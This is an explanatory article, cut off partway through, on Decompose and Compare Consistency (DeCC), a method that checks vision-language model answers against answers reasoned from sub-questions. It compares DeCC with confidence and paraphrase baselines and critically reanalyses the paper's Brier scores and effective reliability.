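# Aishwarya Agrawal on measuring the reliability of vision-language models' answers: Decompose and Compare Consistency (DeCC)

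## Why it is hard to know when a model's answer about an image can be trusted

Decompose and Compare Consistency (DeCC) is a method for judging whether to trust an answer from a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes an image and a text, usually a question, and answers in text. Yang, Yan and Agrawal (2024) published the method in *Decompose and Compare Consistency* at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. They illustrate it with a baseball photograph and the question of which person everyone is staring at. The VLM wrongly answers "Catcher". When it is given simpler questions about the picture, it answers that the batter's focus is on the pitcher, that the umpire and the catcher are both visible, and that the other players and the umpire are looking the same way as the batter. Together, these replies imply that the answer is "Pitcher", and both the VLM and a second, text-only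 language model give that answer when they reason from them.

DeCC gets two answers to a question, one directly from the model and one derived from the model's answers to simpler sub-questions. It marks the direct answer as reliable if the two agree and unreliable if they conflict.

Yang and colleagues assume that a model which understands the question and reasons soundly is less likely to give conflicting answers, which seems plausible. But a user who wants to trust a matching answer needs the converse, that a model whose answers don't conflict is probably right. This does not follow from the assumption, and only experiments can show how often it holds. Yang and colleagues say they are motivated by people's need to decide whether to trust a response, an ability they regard as necessary for building secure systems and improving models further.

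### The task and the authors

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering free-form questions about pictures. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues proposed it in *VQA* (2015) and supplied about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and ten million answers. Before that, the field tested vision models by having them sort pictures into fixed categories such as dogs and cats, Agrawal told the newsletter AI Matters in an interview that also appeared as AIhub's *From Visual Question Answering to multimodal learning* (2026). A blind person who wants help with a photograph has questions beyond such categories, and needs reliable answers because they cannot look at the photograph to check them.

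Aishwarya Agrawal wrote her dissertation on visual question answering (VQA) at Georgia Tech. She is now an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. She also works one day a week as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to her Mila profile. Qian Yang, the paper's first author, is a doctoral student who joined Agrawal's group, the MAIR Lab, in September 2023. Weixiang Yan worked on the paper while at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

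The group also used sub-questions to get better answers. In her undated slides *Advancing Multimodal Vision-Language Learning*, Agrawal described work in progress by Yang in which a language model poses sub-questions one at a time and a component named the Justifier accepts or rejects each reply according to a confidence percentage. With the VLM LLaVA, accuracy on A-OKVQA, a set of picture questions that call for common sense and world knowledge, rose from 67.3% to 73.9%. Agrawal criticised earlier work for not checking the reliability of intermediate answers. The Justifier does check them, but it relies on confidence, the kind of signal that the DeCC paper criticises.

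In the talk abstract *Multimodal Vision-Language Learning*, Agrawal (2024) wrote that even GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, struggled to count objects and tell similar images apart, and made up visual facts. According to a talk abstract that MS2Discovery (2025) posted in November, VLMs "still fail embarrassingly" at counting, at spatial relationships and at representing different cultures. Agrawal was more optimistic in the AI Matters interview, where she spoke of basic perception skills as mastered and moved on to culture, data efficiency and robots.

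These statements are hard to reconcile, and later work from her own group supports the abstracts. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write questions that another model gets wrong. The model they tested, the small VLM Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed 47.6% of the valid questions from the trained questioner and 32.2% of those from an untrained one. Because the questioner looks for weaknesses, neither figure measures average accuracy, but simple mistakes evidently persisted. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* tested VLMs on anomalous and ambiguous inputs and found that newer and larger models were more robust than earlier ones but still prone to hallucinate, or invent content, often because they follow instructions too strictly.

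### Average accuracy and the single answer

A benchmark score measures accuracy across many answers, so someone with one answer from a model that is right 70% of the time can't tell from the score whether that answer is correct. The best models that Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) tested in *Reliable Visual Question Answering* scored above 70% on VQA v2, a standard benchmark. The researchers then let the models abstain, using the models' own output probabilities to decide when, and required that no more than 1% of the remaining answers be wrong. With that limit, the models could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions.

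Selective prediction lets a model withhold answers judged unreliable. *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues, 2024) defines its two standard measures, coverage as the share of questions the system answers and risk as the error rate on those questions. A stricter threshold usually lowers both. When Srinivasan and colleagues set the tolerated risk at 10% for the VLM BLIP2, it answered under 4% of the A-OKVQA questions and withheld 94% of its correct answers.

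How much is lost by setting a threshold depends on the confidence score it uses. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. An overconfident model might give answers with 90% confidence when only 60% of them are correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the networks of their day were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier.

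Calibration is not enough for selective prediction. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to pick out the wrong answers. An overconfident model may still rank its answers well, for example by giving wrong answers 90% confidence and right ones 97%. A threshold between those scores would separate them, but finding it normally requires questions with known answers.

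### Four existing signals

Yang and colleagues compare DeCC with four other ways of judging an answer. Like DeCC, each labels the answer 1 (reliable) or 0 (unreliable).

Perplexity measures how surprising the model found its own words. A VLM produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a probability given the image *I*, the question *Q* and the tokens before it. For an answer of *n* tokens, the standard definition is

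$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},Q,I)\right)$$

which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Suppose an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. Their product is 0.54, its square root about 0.735, and the perplexity about 1.36. A one-token answer with probability 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25. If the threshold lies at 1.30, the first answer gets a 0 and the second a 1. Total certainty would give a perplexity of exactly 1.

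A cruder approach is to ask the VLM how confident it is. One version prompts the VLM to add a confidence percentage to its answer and sets the verdict to 1 if the percentage exceeds 80. The other prompts it to state whether it is confident in the answer and uses that statement as the verdict.

The last signal is a form of self-consistency, which means getting several answers from one model and checking how much they agree. A VLM rewrites the question in four ways, changing only a few words, so that "A professor is late to class" becomes "A professor is tardy to class". The candidate VLM, the model being judged, answers all four versions. If too many of these answers differ from its direct answer, the verdict is 0. The authors set this limit separately for each model.

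### Overconfidence and confirmation bias

Yang and colleagues argue that perplexity and the two kinds of stated confidence do not track accuracy, because models are not trained to give calibrated confidence and so tend to be overconfident.

There is good evidence that the reliability of a model's confidence depends heavily on the questions. In *Consistency and Uncertainty*, Khan and Fu (2024) let BLIP, a vision-language model, abstain when its confidence was low. On questions like those it had trained on, discarding the least confident 40% of answers left almost perfect accuracy. On questions that needed outside knowledge, and on questions that people had written to trick models, BLIP still got about 40% wrong after abstaining on half. It was overconfident on the trick questions, giving many wrong answers with high confidence, whereas on the outside-knowledge questions it gave many right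 answers with low confidence.

Srinivasan and colleagues are more optimistic. They report that VLMs can give well-calibrated confidence if it is extracted in the right way. For BLIP2 and its relative InstructBLIP, the best way was to ask the model whether its answer was correct and read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no". For LLaVA-1.5, whose 7-billion-parameter version is one of the three models in the DeCC experiments, it was the mean of the token probabilities, which is closely related to perplexity. They used 5,000 questions with known answers to pick the method. They also warn that multiplying token probabilities can make a model look far less sure than it is, because several wordings of the same answer compete for probability. Likelihood can therefore mislead in both directions, so calling it "overconfident" is too simple. The word better fits the case where a model states its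 confidence as a number and nobody has checked such numbers against its accuracy.

The criticism of self-consistency is that it is prone to confirmation bias. A model that has misread a picture will probably misread it again when one word of the question changes, so agreement between its answers can reflect a stable error. For example, a model that wrongly answers "Catcher" to the baseball question may well give the same answer to four slightly different versions of it.

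For this objection, Yang and colleagues cite *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, in which Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied text-only language models and doubted that a single model can evaluate its own output. Their results only partly support this doubt. They tested a self-consistency method that samples several chains of reasoning and abstains when too few reach the same answer. With ChatGPT on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining in 74.3% of cases, compared with 72.6% for the best of their own multi-model methods. The comparison somewhat favours self-consistency, which used labelled data to set its threshold, while the multi-model methods do without such data. Still, the results suggest that confirmation bias does not make self-consistency fail everywhere. DeCC is also exposed to this bias because the same VLM looks at the picture for every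 sub-question, so Yang and colleagues use a separate language model for part of the reasoning.

Yang and colleagues decide against training models to report calibrated confidence, because retraining is inefficient, impractical for someone who wants to compare several VLMs, and impossible for outsiders when a model is closed-source. Temperature scaling avoids retraining by rescaling a finished model's output probabilities with a single number. Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective on most of their datasets, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and a set of questions with known answers to fit the number.

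### The closest forerunners

DeCC builds on an observation that predates it. Khan and Fu credit Selvaraju and colleagues with showing in 2020 that VQA models' answers to reasoning questions can contradict their answers to the simpler perceptual questions underneath. Khan and Fu kept to questions at one level of difficulty. They gave the image and the VLM's answer to a small second model, which generated new questions that should have the same answer, and then counted how often the VLM gave that answer again. The method partly worked, even though many of the generated questions were not true rephrasings. Among outside-knowledge questions on which BLIP's answer survived five rephrasings, BLIP could answer 44% at a risk of 20%, compared with 25% for the whole set. On the trick questions, at a risk of 30%, the share fell from 9% to 4%. Consistency also ranked answers differently from confidence,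 so it adds information. Yang and colleagues do not cite this work, although their paraphrase baseline closely resembles it.

Feng and colleagues use models to check each other's answers. In their cooperative version, several models or several specialised prompts of one model comment on a proposed answer, and a judge model decides whether to accept it. In the competitive version, other models write passages in favour of rival answers, and the first model should abstain if these passages change its answer in a majority of cases. At least one of these methods beat every baseline in 9 of 12 combinations of model and task. DeCC also uses a second opinion, but its text-only model works out its own answer instead of commenting on the direct answer.

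ReCoVERR, the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, most resembles DeCC. In their example, BLIP2 answers with low confidence that a floor has tiles of two colours. When asked which colours, it answers "red and white" with high confidence, which confirms the first answer. ReCoVERR generates related questions like this and keeps the VLM's confident replies that are relevant to the original answer. It then combines them into a premise, and a language model estimates whether the premise entails the original answer. If so, the system gives that answer, which it would otherwise have withheld.

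In one case, using uncalibrated BLIP2 on A-OKVQA with a tolerated risk of 10%, ReCoVERR raised coverage from 3.8% to 26.0%, but the actual error rate rose from 6.1% to 14.3%, exceeding the limit. ReCoVERR needs trustworthy confidence scores to decide which answers to re-examine and which replies count as evidence. It also leaves confident answers unchecked. DeCC uses no confidence scores and checks every direct answer, so it can mark even a confident answer, such as "Catcher", as unreliable.

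## How DeCC turns sub-questions into a verdict

DeCC takes an image, a question and the candidate VLM's direct answer, and outputs a reliability verdict of 1 or 0. It does not replace answers it rejects. Because DeCC uses only the models' text output, it also works with closed models that don't expose their internal probabilities.

### Writing and answering the sub-questions

The decomposer is the model that writes the sub-questions. Yang and colleagues say any VLM could do this job, and they chose InternVL-1.5, which has 25.5 billion parameters. They used it for all three candidates they tested (LLaVA-1.5-7B, Idefics2-8B and InternVL-1.5 itself), so when InternVL-1.5 was the candidate, it answered sub-questions it had written.

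The decomposer takes the image and the question as input and determines how many sub-questions to generate. It generated an average of 3.9 sub-questions per question on VCR, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that require common sense about a pictured scene, and 3.2 on A-OKVQA.

Its prompt asks for short, easily understood "pre-questions" about the visual context that give clues to the main question. Four worked examples follow, which the researchers wrote by hand and supplied without pictures. In one of them, the task is to decide whether an image supports the statement "A professor is late to class", contradicts it or leaves it open. The example splits this into three questions:

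- Is anyone wearing clothes typical of a professor?
- Does that person look late, for instance by being out of breath or looking at a clock?
- Is there a classroom setting, such as desks or a blackboard?

None of these is enough on its own, so a model has to combine the replies. A less successful example splits the statement "Two children play in the park" into whether there are any children in the image and whether the two children are playing in the park. The second question just restates the original statement. With sub-questions like that, DeCC resembles the paraphrase method, in which a model can repeat the same misreading each time the wording changes.

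The candidate VLM answers the sub-questions using the image. Its answers are the main evidence for the later steps, but probably not the only evidence. The decomposer has also seen the image, and a question such as "Is there a whiteboard in the image?" suggests that there is one. A weak candidate may therefore get some help from the stronger model that writes its sub-questions.

### Two reasoned answers and two checks

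The candidate VLM and a text-only language model (LLM) each receive the original question, the sub-questions and the replies, and each reasons its way to its own answer. The LLM is *OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B*, a fine-tuned Mistral model from teknium.

The VLM can still see the image at this stage, so it can ignore its replies to the sub-questions and repeat its first answer. The LLM cannot do this because its only information about the image comes from the sub-questions and replies. Yang and colleagues withhold the image for this reason and regard the LLM's judgement as more objective. However, the LLM cannot recover a detail that no sub-question covered, and it may guess instead. The researchers tested only one LLM in this role, which they list as a limitation.

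If *A* is the direct answer and *A*ᴿ a reasoned answer, a single check is

$$\mathrm{Rel}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } A^{R}=A\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The VLM check uses the VLM's reasoned answer, and the LLM check uses the LLM's. Both checks compare answers by plain string matching, which takes one or two seconds for 1,000 questions. This is adequate for the paper's benchmarks, where most answers are option letters and the rest are very short. With longer answers, string matching would treat two wordings of the same answer as a conflict.

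DeCC compares each reasoned answer with the direct answer, but doesn't compare the two reasoned answers with each other. One VCR question asks why one person is standing over another. The VLM's direct answer was that the first person was taking the other's measurements. Its reasoned answer was that the person was working on a drink order, and the LLM's was that the person was preparing the other for execution. Both checks are 0, so they agree even though all three answers differ. The direct answer was wrong, so the verdict "unreliable" was correct.

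### Combining the checks

Either check can serve as the verdict alone. Yang and colleagues also propose a combined rule, which accepts the result at once if the two checks agree. For example, the VLM was given an A-OKVQA question about which group some people on laptops most likely belong to, with the options work, friends, class and competition. It answered "class". Its answers to the sub-questions were that the setting was a classroom, the people were using laptops and there was a whiteboard. Both reasoned answers were also "class", so both checks were 1 and DeCC marked the direct answer as reliable.

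If the checks disagree, DeCC runs a second round. The decomposer also receives the first sub-questions and replies, with a note that they may lack detail or conflict. It then writes additional sub-questions. In the example of the late professor, these are about the person's age, whether the person is more likely a student or a professor, and whether they are holding books or papers. The candidate can see its earlier replies when it answers. Both models then derive new reasoned answers from both rounds of replies, and DeCC compares these with the direct answer again.

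Let *V*₁ and *L*₁ be the VLM check and the LLM check in the first round, and *V*₂ and *L*₂ the same checks in the second. When *V*₁ and *L*₁ differ, the published algorithm sets

$$\mathrm{Rel}=\begin{cases}V_2 & \text{if } V_2=L_2\\ L_2 & \text{if } V_2=V_1 \text{ and } L_2=L_1\\ V_2 & \text{if } V_2\neq V_1 \text{ and } L_2\neq L_1\end{cases}$$

If exactly one check has changed, the two now agree, and their shared value becomes the verdict. If neither has changed, both models appear confident, and Yang and colleagues prefer the LLM check because the VLM may be biased towards certain responses. If both have changed, they prefer the VLM check. They expect the LLM to change its answer fairly easily because it works without the image, and the VLM to change its answer rarely because of its bias. A change in the VLM's answer could therefore mean that the new replies have overcome the bias.

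Neither check changed for another A-OKVQA question, "What type of birds can be seen in the water?" The options were Georgian hawks, Canadian geese, ducks and Alaskan swans, and the VLM answered "ducks". The first sub-question asked almost the same thing without the options, and the VLM replied "Geese". The VLM still chose "ducks" when it reasoned from its replies, while the LLM chose "Canadian geese". The VLM check was therefore 1 and the LLM check 0.

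In the second round, the VLM answered that the birds were white and floating, which did little to help choose between the options. Both reasoned answers stayed the same, so the checks were still 1 and 0. In that case the rule uses the LLM check, so the verdict is "unreliable". The conflict that exposed the error came from a sub-question that nearly restated the original question, and only the LLM's reasoned answer reflected it.

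The table lists every possible outcome after the checks disagree in the first round.

| VLM check, round 1 | LLM check, round 1 | VLM check, round 2 | LLM check, round 2 | What changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | LLM check only | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | VLM check only | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Both | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | LLM check only | 0 |
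| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | VLM check only | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Neither | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Both | 1 |

In all four rows where the checks still disagree after the second round, the verdict equals the LLM check from the first round. Under Yang and colleagues' rule, both branches give the same result, although they present the branches as a choice between trusting the LLM and trusting the VLM. A check has only two possible values, so if the checks start out different and the VLM check then flips, it must take the LLM check's initial value.

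The table therefore reduces to a simpler rule of keeping the result of the LLM's first check unless the LLM check flips and the VLM check does not. Since this rule would return the same verdict as the table for every question, the experiments cannot show that a reversal by the VLM deserves special trust. The case where both checks change also looks odd, because the LLM's earlier result becomes the verdict even though further evidence has led the LLM to a different one.

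The rule also isn't always cautious. Suppose that in the first round the VLM's reasoned answer contradicts its direct answer, but the LLM's reasoned answer matches the direct answer. In three of the four outcomes that can follow, the rule still marks the direct answer as reliable.

### How a verdict can be wrong

The assumption that a VLM which understands a question will seldom contradict itself concerns only how often right answers pass. How likely a passing answer is to be right also depends on how often wrong answers pass. Suppose a VLM is right 70% of the time and 90% of its right answers pass. If 40% of its wrong answers also pass, 84% of the answers that DeCC marks as reliable are right. If 90% of its wrong answers pass, the figure is 70%, the same as the VLM's accuracy without DeCC.

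DeCC can reject a right answer when the decomposition misleads the two models that reason from it. In the VCR example, the VLM replied that the setting was a dining room, the two people were married, one was serving the other, and the occasion was dinner. By elimination, the correct option was that the standing person was preparing to give a speech. If the VLM had chosen that option directly, the same replies could still have led the two models to the wrong answers they gave, and DeCC would have marked the VLM's correct answer as unreliable.

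Yang and colleagues acknowledge that DeCC depends on the quality of the decomposition and that they have not fully explored other ways of decomposing questions. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared language models' direct and decomposed answers to text-only questions. They checked every decomposition by hand so that a bad one could not make the two answers disagree. DeCC does not include this check. Even a model trained to write sub-questions can do worse with them. In Amjith's *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026), one such model scored 81.0% on simple synthetic scenes when it used sub-questions and 97.6% when it answered directly.

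DeCC can also accept a wrong answer when both routes make the same error. Suppose the people with laptops had been colleagues in a meeting room and the VLM had mistaken it for a classroom. It would probably have answered "class" directly and "Classroom" to the sub-question about the setting. The LLM does not receive the image, so it could not have caught the mistake. All three answers would have agreed, and the verdict would have been "reliable". *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) describes the same weakness in methods that alter the input and check whether the answer stays the same, because a systematic misreading produces the same wrong answer before and after the change.

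Some wrong answers will also pass the consistency check by luck. A model that guesses at random matches the direct answer a quarter of the time with four options and half the time with two. Uninformative sub-questions make such guesses more likely.

### Computing cost

Yang and colleagues timed DeCC on 1,000 questions from each of two benchmarks, with Idefics2-8B as the candidate, and averaged three runs. The figures are seconds per question.

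| Step or method | VCR | A-OKVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the first sub-questions | 3.96 | 3.36 |
| Answering them and deriving the VLM's reasoned answer | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Deriving the LLM's reasoned answer | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Second round, when it takes place | 5.22 | 4.57 |
| **DeCC with the combined rule, on average** | **6.89** | **5.16** |
| Paraphrase method | 4.80 | 3.90 |
| Perplexity or stated confidence | 0.22 | 0.16 |

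DeCC needed a second round for 36.6% of the VCR questions and 25.3% of the A-OKVQA questions. On average, it took over 30 times as long as perplexity, and it took longer than paraphrasing by 44% on VCR and 32% on A-OKVQA. The single-round VLM check took exactly as long as paraphrasing. The slowest variants, which use one check with two rounds, took between 8.35 and 10.20 seconds because they run the second round on every question. The researchers used special software to speed up the LLM but not the other models, so the LLM's times are somewhat low by comparison.

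Writing the first sub-questions takes about four-fifths of the first round's time. Yang and colleagues respond to concerns about computational demands by noting that this step is needed only once per question, because different candidates can answer the same sub-questions. For another candidate of the same speed, with equally frequent second rounds, the average time would fall to about 2.9 seconds on VCR and 1.8 on A-OKVQA. Most of the remaining time comes from the second round, whose sub-questions can't be reused because they build on one candidate's replies. Reuse saves time for researchers who compare several models on a fixed set of questions, but not for a user who asks one model a new question. Paraphrases can be reused in the same way, so this advantage is not specific to DeCC.

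They also reply that DeCC needs no labelled data, whereas perplexity, numerical confidence and paraphrasing all require a threshold, which they tuned on 1,000 questions with known answers. They estimated that labelling took about ten seconds per question, or 10,000 seconds in total. On VCR, DeCC takes 6.67 seconds longer per question than perplexity, so its extra running time exceeds the labelling time after about 1,500 questions. DeCC may still be cheaper well beyond that point, because a second of human work normally costs much more than a second of computing, and specialist questions take longer to label. However, DeCC may still need some labels, because the best-scoring variant differed between the three candidates, and choosing one for a new model could require questions with known answers.

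## What the experiments measured and how much they show

The three VLMs that Yang, Yan and Agrawal tested, LLaVA1.5-7B, Idefics2-8B and InternVL1.5-25.5B, date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are of historical interest only. Each model answered questions from VCR and A-OKVQA, the common-sense benchmarks behind the examples above, and from four other datasets:

- SNLI-VE asks whether a picture supports a statement, as in the example of the late professor.
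- Winoground shows a picture with two captions that use the same words in a different order, and asks which one fits.
- MMMU asks college-level questions from many subjects.
- MathVista asks for mathematical reasoning about images.

The researchers used 800 questions from Winoground, 900 from MMMU and 1,000 from each of the others, which makes 5,700 in total.

### The two scores

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the reliability score and correctness. For *N* answers, with Rel as the verdict and Acc as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

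$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\mathrm{Rel}_i-\mathrm{Acc}_i)^2$$

Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 for forecasts expressed as probabilities, which can be nearly right. DeCC's verdicts are either 0 or 1, so each squared gap is also 0 or 1. The score is therefore the share of verdicts that are wrong, counting both wrong answers that DeCC marks as reliable and right answers that it marks as unreliable.

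Effective reliability comes from Whitehead and colleagues, who wanted one number that rewards a system for answering and penalises it for answering wrongly. For answers that are either right or wrong, their definition is

$$\Phi_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\begin{cases}1 & \text{if answer } i \text{ is trusted and right}\\ -c & \text{if answer } i \text{ is trusted and wrong}\\ 0 & \text{if answer } i \text{ is withheld}\end{cases}$$

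The user sets the penalty *c*, because the harm from a wrong answer depends on the application. Whitehead and colleagues reported results for penalties of 1, 10 and 100, while Yang and colleagues used only 1.

That is a lenient choice. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the penalty for a wrong answer is *c*, trusting it earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 1, any answer that is more likely right than wrong is worth trusting. With a penalty of 10, the answer must be at least 91% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 100, 99%. In Whitehead and colleagues' experiments, the most accurate model with their trained selector answered 79% of questions at a penalty of 1 and got 18% of those wrong. At a penalty of 100, it answered 11% and got 0.6% of those wrong.

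Later work has mostly used higher penalties for wrong answers. In *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025) class even a penalty of 10 as low-stakes and concentrate on 50 and 100, because many real uses cannot accept 5% of answers being wrong. They stop at 100 because a few overconfident errors make the results unstable at higher penalties. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) use a penalty of 2 in *SIEVES*.

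At a cost of 1, effective reliability also adds nothing to the Brier score once the model's accuracy is known. Accuracy is the share of right answers, whether trusted or withheld. Subtracting the right answers that DeCC withholds leaves the right answers it trusts, and subtracting the wrong answers it trusts then gives effective reliability. Since those two subtracted shares add up to the Brier score,

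$$\Phi_1=\text{accuracy}-\mathrm{BS}$$

When two methods judge the same answers, the one with the better Brier score therefore also has the better effective reliability, by the same number of points. On LLaVA, for example, DeCC improves on the best baseline by 3.0 points on both scores. Yang and colleagues report these gains as an 8.7% reduction in the Brier score and a 16.5% increase in effective reliability. The percentages differ only because the starting values differ.

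Neither the Brier score nor effective reliability gives the error rate among trusted answers, which is what a user most needs to know. Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are right. A method that trusts all of them makes 30 wrong verdicts, so its Brier score is 30% and its effective reliability is 40%. A method that trusts 50 right answers and 10 wrong ones also makes 30 wrong verdicts (10 wrong answers trusted and 20 right ones withheld), so it gets the same two scores. But 30% of the answers the first method trusts are wrong, compared with 17% for the second. If the penalty for trusting a wrong answer were 10 instead of 1, effective reliability would be −230% for the first method and −50% for the second.

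The paper doesn't report this split. Yang and colleagues explain that they could not measure coverage at a fixed error rate because that requires graded scores that rank answers. This is true, but a method with yes-or-no verdicts still has one coverage and one error rate, and they could have published both. Rodriguez and Rohrbach consider a purely binary decision too rigid because nobody knows in advance how much risk a user will accept.

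With LLaVA, effective reliability at a penalty of 1 per wrong answer is negative for all five DeCC variants on MathVista and for four of the five on MMMU. A negative score means that more than half of the trusted answers were wrong, so withholding every answer, which scores 0, would have been better.

### Accuracies that do not add up

Some of the accuracies printed in the paper don't fit the formula. The main results give LLaVA an accuracy of 67.3% on A-OKVQA, but its Brier score and effective reliability for perplexity add up to 77.8%. For Idefics2 on VCR, the printed accuracy is 78.6% and the sum is 62.3%.

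A separate table, in which Yang and colleagues tried different perplexity thresholds, supports the sums. With the threshold at 1.0, practically every answer has a perplexity above it and gets a verdict of 0. Those verdicts are wrong only when the answer is right, so the Brier score equals the accuracy. The table's scores at this threshold are 77.8% and 62.3%, the same as the sums. All accuracies used below come from this table. Yang and colleagues don't report the comparisons based on them, which are calculated here from the paper's tables.

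For Idefics2, the Brier score and effective reliability of some DeCC variants add up to a figure as much as 3.3 points away from the accuracy, so at least one of the two must be wrong. These differences nearly cancel out in the combined rule's averages. For the two baselines that ask the VLM to state its confidence, the sums suggest that the request changed the answers. When LLaVA is asked for numerical confidence, its implied accuracy is 34.0% on SNLI-VE and 72.0% on Winoground, compared with 56.4% and 63.5% for its ordinary direct answers. These baselines therefore evaluate different answers from those DeCC evaluates. Neither is the strongest baseline on average for any model, so the main comparison does not depend on them.

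### The published results

The table gives mean Brier scores over the six datasets, in percent. Lower is better.

| Method | LLaVA | Idefics2 | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 34.3 (paraphrase) | 35.6 (perplexity) | 27.6 (perplexity) |
| VLM check, one round | 36.7 | 30.8 | **26.8** |
| VLM check, two rounds | 36.0 | 31.0 | 27.0 |
| LLM check, one round | 32.4 | 34.8 | 33.8 |
| LLM check, two rounds | **31.3** | 32.5 | 30.9 |
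| Combined rule | 31.4 | **30.5** | 29.1 |

The best DeCC variant beats the best baseline on every model, by 3.0 points on LLaVA, 5.1 on Idefics2 and 0.8 on InternVL. Yang and colleagues conclude that the best variant depends on how strong the candidate model is. LLaVA, the weakest, reasons poorly over its own replies and shows confirmation bias, so the LLM check works best. Idefics2 and the LLM complement each other, and InternVL is strong enough to reason well over its replies without the LLM.

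Two of the three wins that support this interpretation are very small. The LLM check beats the combined rule by 0.1 points on LLaVA, and the combined rule beats the VLM check by 0.3 points on Idefics2. The two checks differ more clearly from LLaVA to InternVL, where the single-round VLM check improves by almost ten points while the single-round LLM check stays between 32.4 and 34.8.

A similar pattern appears across datasets, where the single-round LLM check generally does better than the single-round VLM check when the model is less accurate. The three models and six datasets make 18 cases. The LLM check does better in all five cases where the model answers fewer than 44% of the questions correctly. The VLM check does better in 12 of the other 13, and is half a point behind in the last, LLaVA on VCR. For InternVL, the VLM check works best overall, but the LLM check does better on MMMU, where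 the model gets 43.6% right.

This might have little to do with how well the models reason. The LLM cannot see the picture, so its answer probably matches the direct answer less often. A check that rejects many answers will score well wherever most answers are wrong, even if it is poor at identifying which ones are wrong. The paper does not report how many answers each check passed, which would help decide between the two explanations.

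Yang and colleagues also tested whether the results depend on how the decomposer picks its words. In the main experiments it always chose the most probable next token. For this test it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, at two temperatures (settings for how random the choice is). The candidate was Idefics2, tested on VCR, A-OKVQA and Winoground. The VLM check's mean Brier score hardly changed, from 22.3 without sampling to 22.4 at temperature 0.8 and 23.0 at 0.9. The best baseline on these datasets, paraphrasing, scored 25.6.

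Only the VLM check outperforms the baselines under every setting, although the researchers write that DeCC does. The combined rule scored 27.4, 26.3 and 27.7, worse than paraphrasing each time. The LLM check scored about 33, worse than three of the four baselines at every setting. The test shows that the VLM check is stable when the sampling changes, on three datasets where Idefics2 is fairly accurate.

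Yang and colleagues also measured the variety of sub-questions, because VLMs tend to answer "yes" when asked whether an object is in a picture, even if it isn't. Sub-questions of the same type as the original might carry over the same bias. On average, each original question led to sub-questions of at least 2.1 types, such as yes-or-no, colour and number. They infer that this variety reduces the effect of bias, but they did not compare verdicts from varied sub-questions with verdicts from sub-questions of a single type.

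### Does DeCC beat every baseline?

On each of the three models, at least one DeCC variant beats the best baseline, but no single variant does so on all three. The VLM check loses on LLaVA, and the LLM check and the combined rule lose on InternVL, where the combined rule scores 29.1, worse than perplexity's 27.6.

It is unfair, though, to compare one DeCC variant with whichever baseline does best on each model, because someone without labelled questions has to choose one method for all models. The combined rule has the best average score over the three models, at 30.3, compared with 33.5 for perplexity and 34.2 for paraphrasing. It also beats paraphrasing on each model. DeCC is therefore a stronger candidate for a default method than its loss on InternVL suggests, although three models is a small sample.

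The paper gives no error intervals. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that researchers report standard errors, which measure how far a score would typically vary with a different sample of questions, and also analyse the differences between models on the same questions. For a share *p* measured on *N* questions, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a model with 50% accuracy on 164 questions, which has a standard error of 4 points. Since DeCC's Brier score is a share of wrong verdicts, the formula applies to it directly. On SNLI-VE, perplexity gives wrong verdicts for 28.0% of InternVL's 1,000 answers, so the standard error is 1.4 points. For a mean of six datasets, one adds the six squared standard errors, takes the square root and divides by six. This gives about 0.58 points for perplexity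 and 0.57 for the VLM check. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{0.58^2+0.57^2}\approx 0.8$$

The gain on InternVL is also 0.8 points, about the size of the sampling error, so a 95% interval would run from roughly −0.8 to 2.4 points.

The two methods judge the same answers, so their errors are probably not independent and the true standard error may be smaller than the estimate. A question-by-question comparison would show whether it is, but the paper does not contain the necessary data. A difference of 0.8 points would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the two methods disagreed on fewer than about one question in ten. The gain on LLaVA is more than three times its estimated standard error, and the gain on Idefics2 is almost six times its own, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain them.

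The gain on InternVL also depends on one dataset, MathVista. The VLM check does better than perplexity on three datasets and worse on three, but its lead on MathVista is 12.7 points. Without MathVista, perplexity would average 25.8 and the VLM check 27.4.

### Tuning

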